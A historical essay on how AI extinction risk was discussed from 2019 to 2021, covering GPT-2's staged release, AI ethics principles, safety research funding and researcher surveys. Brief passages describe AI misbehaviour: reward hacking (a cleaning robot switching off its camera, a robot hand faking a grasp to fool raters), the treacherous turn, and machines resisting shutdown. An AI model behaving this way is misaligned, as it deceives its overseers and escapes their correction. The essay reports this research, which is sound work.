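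OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had some influence. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, also staged the release of its own fake-news generator, Grover, though its head, Oren Etzioni, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay was pointless for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. But a leak could undo a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator online before publishing the model, and someone leaked it 12 days after the online version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

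A rehearsal can also weaken later warnings if the audience thinks it is real. People who heard in February that a program was too dangerous to release, and in November that everyone could use it and it had done no harm, had reason to doubt the next warning. Clark was more critical later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quoted Clark, by then at Anthropic, comparing AI forecasts to market bets, where someone can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

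### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 never uses the word "dangerous", although people remember the model as "too dangerous" to release. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in The Independent, attributed the claim to OpenAI itself, but every statement it quoted from the company was milder. Its opening sentence also described OpenAI as backed by Elon Musk, who had left the company's board a year earlier.

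Clark had told reporters that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that this might change after two or three more years of progress, according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* OpenAI's staff later explained that they had been unsure the model was safe, but had not known it to be dangerous. The Next Web blamed OpenAI as well as the press for the confusion, because the company's email to journalists had mixed an announcement about one program with an argument about publishing AI in general. That seems fair, since a company that withholds a product over safety fears can expect editors to write "too dangerous", whatever qualifications it adds.

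The Guardian went further and told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse". Headlines like this complicate counts of news coverage. Crépel and Cardon classified articles by their headlines, so they could have counted this one among stories about machines threatening humanity, even though OpenAI had warned of fake news, impersonation and spam.

### Why both became stories about misinformation

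Reporters who wrote about fake news in their coverage of GPT-2 were following OpenAI's own emphasis. The company's founders had set out to make AGI safe and widely available, but its GPT-2 announcement did not mention AGI or extinction. OpenAI listed misleading news first among the misuses and said the public would need to become more sceptical of text, as deepfakes already required with images.

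A reporter could give GPT-2 a sentence and print the story it invented, and readers could judge in a minute whether it would have fooled them. With an election approaching, they could easily imagine who might use the model. Congress already had committees investigating disinformation, and legislators could require labels or ban certain videos.

The people most concerned about AGI might have focused instead on GPT-2's scale and the range of its skills. It had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, had learned from more than ten times as much text, and had picked up several skills that nobody had trained it for. OpenAI expected further gains from more computing power and data. If that was right, a company could make AI much more general largely by spending more money. Stuart Russell had begun to suspect this after AlphaGo. MIT Technology Review reported on the day of the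 announcement that OpenAI had set out to build a general-purpose language program, but its article was mainly about fake news.

In September 2019 OpenAI published an experiment with GPT-2 that came closer to Bostrom's concern and seems to have attracted little press coverage. Researchers were training the 774-million-parameter version to write text that people rated highly. One night, a coding error reversed the goal, so the model learned to write text that people would rate lowest. The researchers had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and by the time they woke up the model was producing nothing else. They fixed the error and ran the training again.

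## Statements of AI ethics principles, 2016 to 2021

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it cited its charter, an April 2018 statement of principles in which it had said that safety concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Many companies, governments and research groups issued such statements between 2016 and 2021. Few countries had laws specific to AI, so institutions commonly answered public concern with a list of principles. Existential risk was prominent in one of the earliest lists, but the international bodies that wrote the most official ones left it out or limited it to a short paragraph and a footnote.

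### From Asilomar to UNESCO

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a forum for discussing good practice, and agreed on eight tenets. Members promised to protect privacy, make AI reliable and secure, and oppose uses that violated human rights. None of the tenets concerned superintelligence, although Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, one of the partnership's first two chairs, had signed the 2015 letter on AI safety.

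In early January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, which CSER (2017) described as a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. Small groups of participants discussed and rewrote a list of principles, and the organisers then surveyed everyone on each version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute.

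Five of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are about longer-term issues. The signers agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. They wanted strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and wanted superintelligence developed only for the benefit of all humanity. They also agreed that AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", required planning in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact usually means the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability, so even someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign.

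The other 18 principles cover subjects such as safety, privacy and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Under one of them, any autonomous system involved in a court decision should provide an explanation that a competent person can check. The list does not include the word "bias", although it came eight months after ProPublica's report on COMPAS.

OpenAI's charter was mostly about AGI. The company promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Google's principles of June 2018, which followed the protest over Project Maven, were more typical of a large company. Besides its pledge on weapons, Google promised to seek social benefit, avoid unfair bias, test for safety and protect privacy. It did not mention AGI, although building AGI was DeepMind's stated aim.

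Governments were no more specific about advanced AI. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted five principles, under which AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, and be transparent, safe and accountable. In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a longer recommendation with ten principles. The members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their general behaviour) or mass surveillance. China was among them, which suggests that agreeing required little of a government. None of the OECD's or UNESCO's principles was about superintelligence or extinction.

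The Beijing AI Principles, which a state-backed Chinese research institute issued in May 2019 with leading universities and companies, were also an exception to this pattern. They encouraged continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence.

### What the documents had in common

By 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decisions, had listed at least 160 sets of guidelines in its inventory, Crépel and Cardon noted. Several groups of researchers read large samples of such documents to find out what they agreed on. The most cited survey is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), which covers 84 documents:

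| Principle | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

Beneficence, or doing good, appeared in about half. No principle appeared in all 84.

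In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a study of 36 prominent documents. They found fairness in all of them, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. Their figures are higher partly because their themes were broader. Fairness, for example, included sharing AI's benefits widely, so the Asilomar principles could count towards it without mentioning bias.

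The agreement was also more limited than it appears from these numbers. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) stressed Jobin and colleagues' finding that the documents diverged on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. For example, Northpointe and ProPublica could both have endorsed a principle that AI should be fair and still disagreed about COMPAS.

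Neither survey had a separate category for existential risk. Jobin and colleagues summarised the field in 11 principles without using the word "extinction". They grouped harm, safety, security and precaution under non-maleficence, so a warning about extinction would probably have been counted there, along with commitments to protect databases from hackers. Their figures therefore can't show how many documents mentioned extinction.

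### Advanced AI in the European guidelines

How existential risk was dropped is easiest to trace in the European Union's guidelines, because a detailed draft survives and several people described the negotiations. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG). It asked them for non-binding ethics guidelines and separate recommendations on policy and investment.

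AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published on 18 December 2018, adopted five principles from AI4People, a project led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair and operate transparently. The first four came from medical ethics. Floridi's team had arrived at the five by combining six earlier lists, including the Asilomar principles and the Partnership on AI's tenets. "Do no harm" covers causing human extinction, but a reader of the five principles would not know that one of the six earlier lists had singled out existential risk.

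The draft returned to the subject in a section on "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were AI that has subjective experience, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The experts wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but that the harm could in some cases be very high, and they recommended spending resources to reduce the uncertainty. They also warned that the section had been "highly controversial" within the group.

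A footnote explained the experts' concern that an AGI system might design a more powerful successor, which might design another, and that the result might no longer share human values even if the original designers had built them in carefully. Bostrom usually worried instead about a machine that keeps pursuing a bad goal. Both are failures of alignment, but the footnote did not mention extinction as a possible result.

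More than 500 people commented on the draft. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent advice, which they posted as *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*. The comments were as divided on AGI as the group itself was.

The final guidelines, released on 8 April 2019, included one short paragraph that recommended regular assessment of long-term concerns but did not name any. The examples moved to a footnote, which recorded that some members thought superintelligence could be such a risk and many others thought this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote in *No red lines* that the section had disappeared completely. This is a slight exaggeration, but the final guidelines did omit the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values.

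### Why consensus favoured present harms

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, described its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group's rules required members to vote on a document only if they could not reach consensus. They argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real examples of such risks.

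This helps to explain why privacy survived such negotiations and superintelligence did not. A company, a trade union and a philosopher can all support privacy while meaning different things by it, and none of them has to predict anything. Anyone who signs a warning about superintelligence accepts that it may be possible to build, and a member who thinks that is science fiction may feel foolish signing. Vaguer wording can settle many disputes over what a principle means, but the dispute over superintelligence was about whether it belonged in the document at all.

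Consensus also lets a few determined people block a passage. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in. Floridi had written in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. Under the 90% threshold used at Asilomar, five of the 52 experts could have objected without blocking a principle. A passage on superintelligence would probably still have failed, since "many others" also thought the risk unrealistic.

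The Asilomar participants also set a high threshold for agreement, and their principles still included existential risk, so requiring broad agreement doesn't always exclude it. The Future of Life Institute had organised their conference, and people who already took advanced AI seriously were much more likely to attend. The European Commission, by contrast, had chosen its experts to represent industry, universities and civil society across 28 countries.

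Cutting a disputed passage also takes much less time than resolving a dispute about the future of AI, and the group had only six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it, while working on its policy recommendations.

Disagreement could weaken passages about present harms too. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They suggested prohibiting autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that conceals what it is. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final text described these uses as concerns instead.

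### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. Wagner complained in *Ethics as an escape* (2018) that ethics was becoming the new "industry self-regulation". Metzinger (2019) said in slides for a panel at the European Parliament that people practised ethics washing by organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace laws.

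Metzinger had some evidence from his own group. Twenty-three of its 52 members came from companies, and Klöver and Fanta counted 26 after including lobbying associations. Only four were ethicists. In a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks, but he also called them the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger write some unsuccessful passages, shared his disappointment.

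Industry pressure may explain the loss of the red lines, but it poorly explains why superintelligence was cut. The two members whom Klöver and Fanta named as threatening to leave were academics. Smuha also wrote that the division over AGI was often not between companies and everyone else. Neither Smuha, who was defending the process, nor Metzinger, who was attacking it, blamed companies for this cut, and their opposing positions make that more convincing.

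Google's advisory council became the best-known failed attempt by a company at ethical oversight. On 26 March 2019 Google announced eight outside members, including Floridi, to advise it on applying its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. One of the other members soon withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

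The council could only give advice, so critics had reason to doubt that it would have restrained Google. It collapsed in a dispute over its membership before reviewing any product, so nobody can know what it would have recommended or whether Google would have listened. Google's principles did affect its conduct at first, since it cited them as one reason for withdrawing from the Pentagon's cloud contract. Google's removal of the weapons pledge in 2025 is better evidence for the critics, because it showed that a company can cancel a voluntary promise when its interests change.

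Broader evidence also suggested that companies' conduct had changed little. In a McKinsey survey described in the *2021 AI Index Report*, companies paid comparatively little attention to fairness. Fewer companies considered privacy risks relevant in 2020 than in 2019, and the share taking steps to reduce them had not changed. A likely reason, according to Crépel and Cardon, was that AI developers had borrowed medicine's principles without having its professional culture or bodies that could enforce standards.

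Metzinger extended the charge to universities. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his warning that technology firms were funding academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action. He proposed that Europe spend 12.5% of its AI investment on an ethics centre and a network of university teaching. This would have benefited philosophers, but that doesn't make his criticism wrong.

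### Did the principles delay law or prepare it?

Smuha replied that it was unfair to blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them. She also pointed to the group's second report, published in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. In it, the experts recommended considering mandatory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

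Klöver and Fanta reported that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time. But it still published the second report by the summer deadline, so the guidelines cannot have delayed that work by more than a few months.

The Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020. Two ethicists from the group criticized it in a Tagesspiegel Background article, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, saying that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

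That law covers three of Metzinger's four red lines, at least in part. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It exempts military AI. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, accuracy and good data, also closely resemble those in the guidelines. The European Commission says the group's work contributed to its approach. The similarities support this claim, though the Commission would naturally want to present its policy as consistent.

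This is strong evidence that the European guidelines were more than a substitute for regulation. It does not show the same for companies' own charters, most of which led to no law. The guidelines' contents also mattered, because officials started from them when they wrote binding rules. The 2021 proposal classified AI mainly by its intended use, such as hiring, policing or border control, and had no category for a system whose danger came from its general abilities.

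## Research, funding and the audiences that stayed concerned

While most officials left superintelligence out of their principles, the small field that studied how to control it was growing. In 2014 Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did almost all the work aimed at reducing existential risk from AI, and together they spent about $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations were doing some work of this kind, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Many of the new researchers described the danger in much drier terms than Musk or Hawking had, which made the problem easier for engineers to work on but probably less interesting to newspapers.

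### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five problems that engineers could start testing at once. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called their subject accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by a badly designed machine learning system. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

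| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Turn off its camera, because it earns a reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

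The first two problems are small versions of the badly chosen goal Bostrom described. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

The problems were harder than they looked. An engineer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. The engineer could penalize any change to the room, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing it. Another option is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define. A robot that stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps moving.

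Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having influence, using a measure from information theory that depends on how many outcomes the robot can choose between. A robot that can only press or not press a button has two options, which count as one bit of influence (log₂ 2 = 1) even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes.

Researchers could test ideas like these in simple simulations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the 2016 list a "landmark paper", describes one test in which a program must get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. It also reports that treating the programmer's stated goal as incomplete avoided some side effects.

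One benefit of this approach was that sceptics about superintelligence could still work on problems such as keeping a cleaning robot from breaking vases. But engineers can see such a robot break something and then correct it, so the approach left out Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until it is too powerful to correct. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the danger that a machine might stop people from shutting it down, but only briefly, as an interesting problem in its own right.

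### Teaching machines what people want

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to give a machine a goal without writing it down. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had worked on the 2016 list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes how they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to score the clips in a way that predicted these choices. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), so a clip that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The robot then practised movements that earned high scores, the person judged new clips, and the cycle repeated.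 The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a goal by hand, which produced a clumsier flip.

The method had a weakness predicted in the 2016 list. In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The network had learned what looked good to the person, which is not always what the person wanted. In 2019, OpenAI used a version of this method on GPT-2, and a coding error reversed the program's goal overnight.

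Bostrom had argued that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley studied whether this would still hold if the machine were unsure what its owner wanted.

Suppose a machine thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the owner turns it off only when the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does best by letting the owner turn it off.

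The result depends on the machine being unsure whether the action is good, because a machine that is certain it is good gains nothing by waiting. It also depends on the owner's judgement. In this example, the machine would do better to ignore an owner who chose wrongly more than 40% of the time. A superintelligence might well conclude that its owner was that unreliable, or that it already knew what people wanted. Still, the result was a precise answer to one of Bostrom's main arguments, and other researchers could check it and look for its limits.

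### New centres and their funding

Much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its largest grants to AI organisations in these years included:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.6 million over five years |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |
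| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | January 2021 | $12.0 million over five years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | January 2021 | $8 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years |

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human Compatible AI 2016* gives the reasons for the first grant to the Berkeley centre, which Russell led. The foundation thought a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety research as a normal part of machine learning and make it easier for researchers to choose it as a career. It also knew of no equally senior mainstream academic more focused than Russell on reducing the risks of advanced AI. It gave only a 50% chance that within two years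 the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. The foundation more than doubled its support in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

The grant to OpenAI was more controversial. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as the start of a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI, whose backers had promised $1 billion, needed the money less than it needed the approval of people who worried about AI. That is plausible, but the board seat also gave those people some influence over a company that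 was going to build advanced AI anyway.

In early 2017 Allan Dafoe was at Yale, where a small team studying the global politics of AI worked for little or no pay. By 2018 he was leading a new centre for this research, the Centre for the Governance of AI at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which published his and Zhang's survey of the American public.

The Georgetown centre, CSET, received about $102 million of the $149 million in the table. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that American security officials often concentrated on keeping a technological lead, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may make them more likely. The foundation wanted officials to hear from advisers who took accidents seriously. CSET says it grew to more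 than 50 full-time staff and produced more than 120 reports. It studied AI and security in general, so only some of this money can count as spending on extinction risk.

Estimated spending on AI safety grew rapidly from a very low level. AI Impacts put the total at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites later estimates of about $40 million for 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. These estimates cover different things, so they can't give an exact growth rate. Even $50 million would have been less than a thousandth of the $68 billion that companies invested in AI in 2020. In 2021, donors who had made money from cryptocurrency gave nearly $20 million to MIRI, and the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about 100 times the field's spending in 2016.

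Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic to build large AI models and study how to make them safe. In May 2021 it announced $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That was about three times the whole field's estimated spending in 2019, though much of it would pay for building models. Anthropic promised systems that would be more reliable and easier to interpret and steer, which sounded more like the accident problems listed in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" than like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

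### Did the field choose to be quiet?

Some of the people most worried about extinction avoided publicity. In February 2017 AI Impacts reported that few projects focused on outreach, largely because organisations were "stepping carefully" for fear of presenting the subject badly. It suggested someone might take on this work within a year or two.

That May, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating charity, gave the fullest explanation of this caution. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) compared the mass media to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. He judged each way of communicating by how many ideas it could carry, how deeply it could explain them, whether it reached people in a setting where they change their minds, and whether the speaker could correct misunderstandings. A long private conversation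 does well on these criteria, unlike a political argument on Twitter, which fails all four.

Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Philosophers had qualified this idea at length, but one headline reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." He wrote that the centre had therefore turned from the mass media toward books, podcasts and conferences. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* later described the model as widely referenced among effective altruists.

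Vaughan was writing about effective altruism in general and did not discuss AI. But effective altruists provided much of AI safety's funding and many of its staff, and comparisons with the *Terminator* films had distorted Bostrom's argument in the way Vaughan described.

*2018 AI safety literature review and charity* called MIRI the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI. In November 2018, MIRI's director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that the group would keep most of its discoveries private unless it had a specific reason to publish them.

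Soares worried that research on alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which discoveries would do so. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible error in a calculation, which makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it would be harmless. Probability theory can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it helped people invent the programs that do. Soares also said that MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and that explaining half-finished ideas took time away from research.

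He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and get useful criticism, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved support. A sceptic could add that secrecy meant to contain dangerous research also shields bad research from criticism.

MIRI's policy covered technical results and did not stop anyone from warning the public. Soares did write that MIRI's alignment research was not outreach, but his reason was that plenty of others were already doing outreach. He thought that efforts to influence people and build the field made up most of the activity motivated by concern about AGI. Soares was counting efforts to win over other researchers, while AI Impacts was describing a lack of projects devoted to outreach, so their accounts don't conflict. The field was putting much more effort into persuading machine learning researchers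 than into persuading the public.

Some organisations were also wary of attracting the government's attention. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET at Georgetown, it listed as a risk that the centre might draw attention to AI and lead to harmful early regulation. Musk also thought AI was dangerous, but he was asking for regulation as soon as possible during the same period.

These choices probably explain only a small part of the change in press coverage. MIRI's research was abstract mathematics, and Soares wrote that even specialists looked at the group "kind of funny" when it was excited about a result, so secrecy cannot have reduced its coverage much. The Future of Life Institute kept seeking publicity, as it did with *Slaughterbots*. When OpenAI briefed reporters about GPT-2, most of them wrote about fake news.

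The field's caution about publicity may have mattered more in 2018, when Hawking died and Musk gave up. A field that wanted public attention could have trained new spokespeople and offered them to editors. Nobody ran such a campaign on a large scale, so we can't know whether editors would have been interested.

### Books, podcasts and forums

People who wanted the full argument could find it more easily than in 2014. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017, became a bestseller, and Barack Obama listed it among his favourite books of 2018. It opens with a story in which a company secretly builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners throughout. They use it to make films, then to buy up news organisations and finally to take control of the world. Tegmark then describes a dozen possible futures. In some, people live comfortably alongside AI, while in others they are extinct or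 kept like animals in a zoo.

Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in October 2019. The book used social media feeds as an example of misalignment and presented his group's work on machines that are uncertain about their goals to general readers. Russell proposed that engineers stop giving machines fixed goals. Instead, a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them from what people do. In late 2021 the BBC gave AI several hours of airtime when Russell delivered its annual Reith Lectures, a series of four.

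Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He compared many threats to humanity and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Unaligned AI was the largest risk, at one in ten, compared with one in 30 for an engineered pandemic and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord presented these figures as rough personal judgements. He also pointed out that people spend more each year on ice cream than on making sure new technology doesn't destroy them.

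Podcasts gave researchers much more time than a news report did. 80,000 Hours started one in 2017, with interviews that often lasted two or three hours, and the Future of Life Institute also had one. In 2018 researchers opened the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. These were the kinds of outlet Vaughan had recommended, and they mostly reached people who were already curious. Bostrom reached a larger audience on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2019, but the two spent much of the time arguing about whether the world is a computer simulation.

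### Politicians' occasional remarks

Politicians occasionally mentioned the danger but usually set it aside. In an October 2016 interview with Wired, Obama said he had told his national security team not to worry too much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about people breaking into computer systems. In September 2019 Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". The line got attention as a joke, and Johnson proposed no measures to prevent AI from killing people.

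Two years later, in September 2021, his government said in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It also promised to assess long-term AI safety across government. The strategy was mostly about investment, skills and economic growth, and this passage required nothing of companies.

Even so, this was much clearer than the European experts' statement in 2019, perhaps because a government can publish its own view, while the experts needed 52 people to agree. Ord and two colleagues had published a report that June urging Britain to prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI. It is unclear how much they influenced the government's wording, but a few well-placed readers may have mattered more than a large audience.

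### What machine learning researchers believed

Many researchers outside these circles also thought a catastrophe was possible, according to two surveys of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey behind AI Impacts' forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the forecasts from the second survey, which took place mainly in autumn 2019.

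| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 2% |

Both surveys gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Only 373 of the 2019 respondents answered the question about outcomes. Another paper on the 2019 survey gives a response rate of 17%, because it counts everyone contacted, including people from the 2016 survey.

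In each survey, about four in five researchers did not reply, and people with strong views might have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by not mentioning the survey's subject in the invitation. They found that the people who replied differed only slightly in seniority and nationality from those who didn't, but had fewer citations on average.

The fall from 5% to 2% is weak evidence that concern declined, partly because the question changed. In 2016 it was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2019 most respondents read about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical worker, which may sound less threatening. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues combined the possible outcomes into one score from very bad to very good, the average was slightly more optimistic than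 in 2016, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The wording of a question could change the answers greatly. The 2016 survey's even-odds date for machines that could do every task was 2061, 45 years away. Among other researchers, who were asked about every occupation, which is logically almost the same thing, it was 122 years away. The 5% and 2% figures therefore can't be treated as measurements of the risk, but they do show that a typical respondent was unwilling to rule out extinction.

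Grace and colleagues also showed respondents part of Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. About 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field. Most (63%) thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems, while about 8% thought it was more valuable. Many researchers evidently thought the problem was real but could wait, which was a milder version of Andrew Ng's view.

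Support for safety research seems to have grown. In 2016, just under half of survey respondents wanted society to give it higher priority. In 2019, 68% did, as Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the increase may have come from a change in how the surveys defined safety research. The 2016 survey described it as research on reducing AI's risks and gave long-term existential risk as one example, while the 2019 survey described it as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. More people could support the second description without believing in superintelligence.

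The 2019 respondents also rated the importance of the 13 problems from Zhang and Dafoe's survey of the American public. Their top five were critical failures of AI systems, bias in criminal justice, privacy, surveillance and the safety of driverless cars. They rated critical failures and bias in criminal justice slightly more important than the public had, and value alignment less important.

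## GPT-3, the pandemic and the return of concern after ChatGPT

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. It was a clearer step toward general AI than AlphaGo, which could only play Go, but there is little sign that it revived public concern about extinction. That concern returned in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The delay is a test of one explanation for the quiet years, that people did not worry about general AI because they could not see any.

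### What GPT-3 could do

Like GPT-2, GPT-3 worked by predicting the next word. But it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40.

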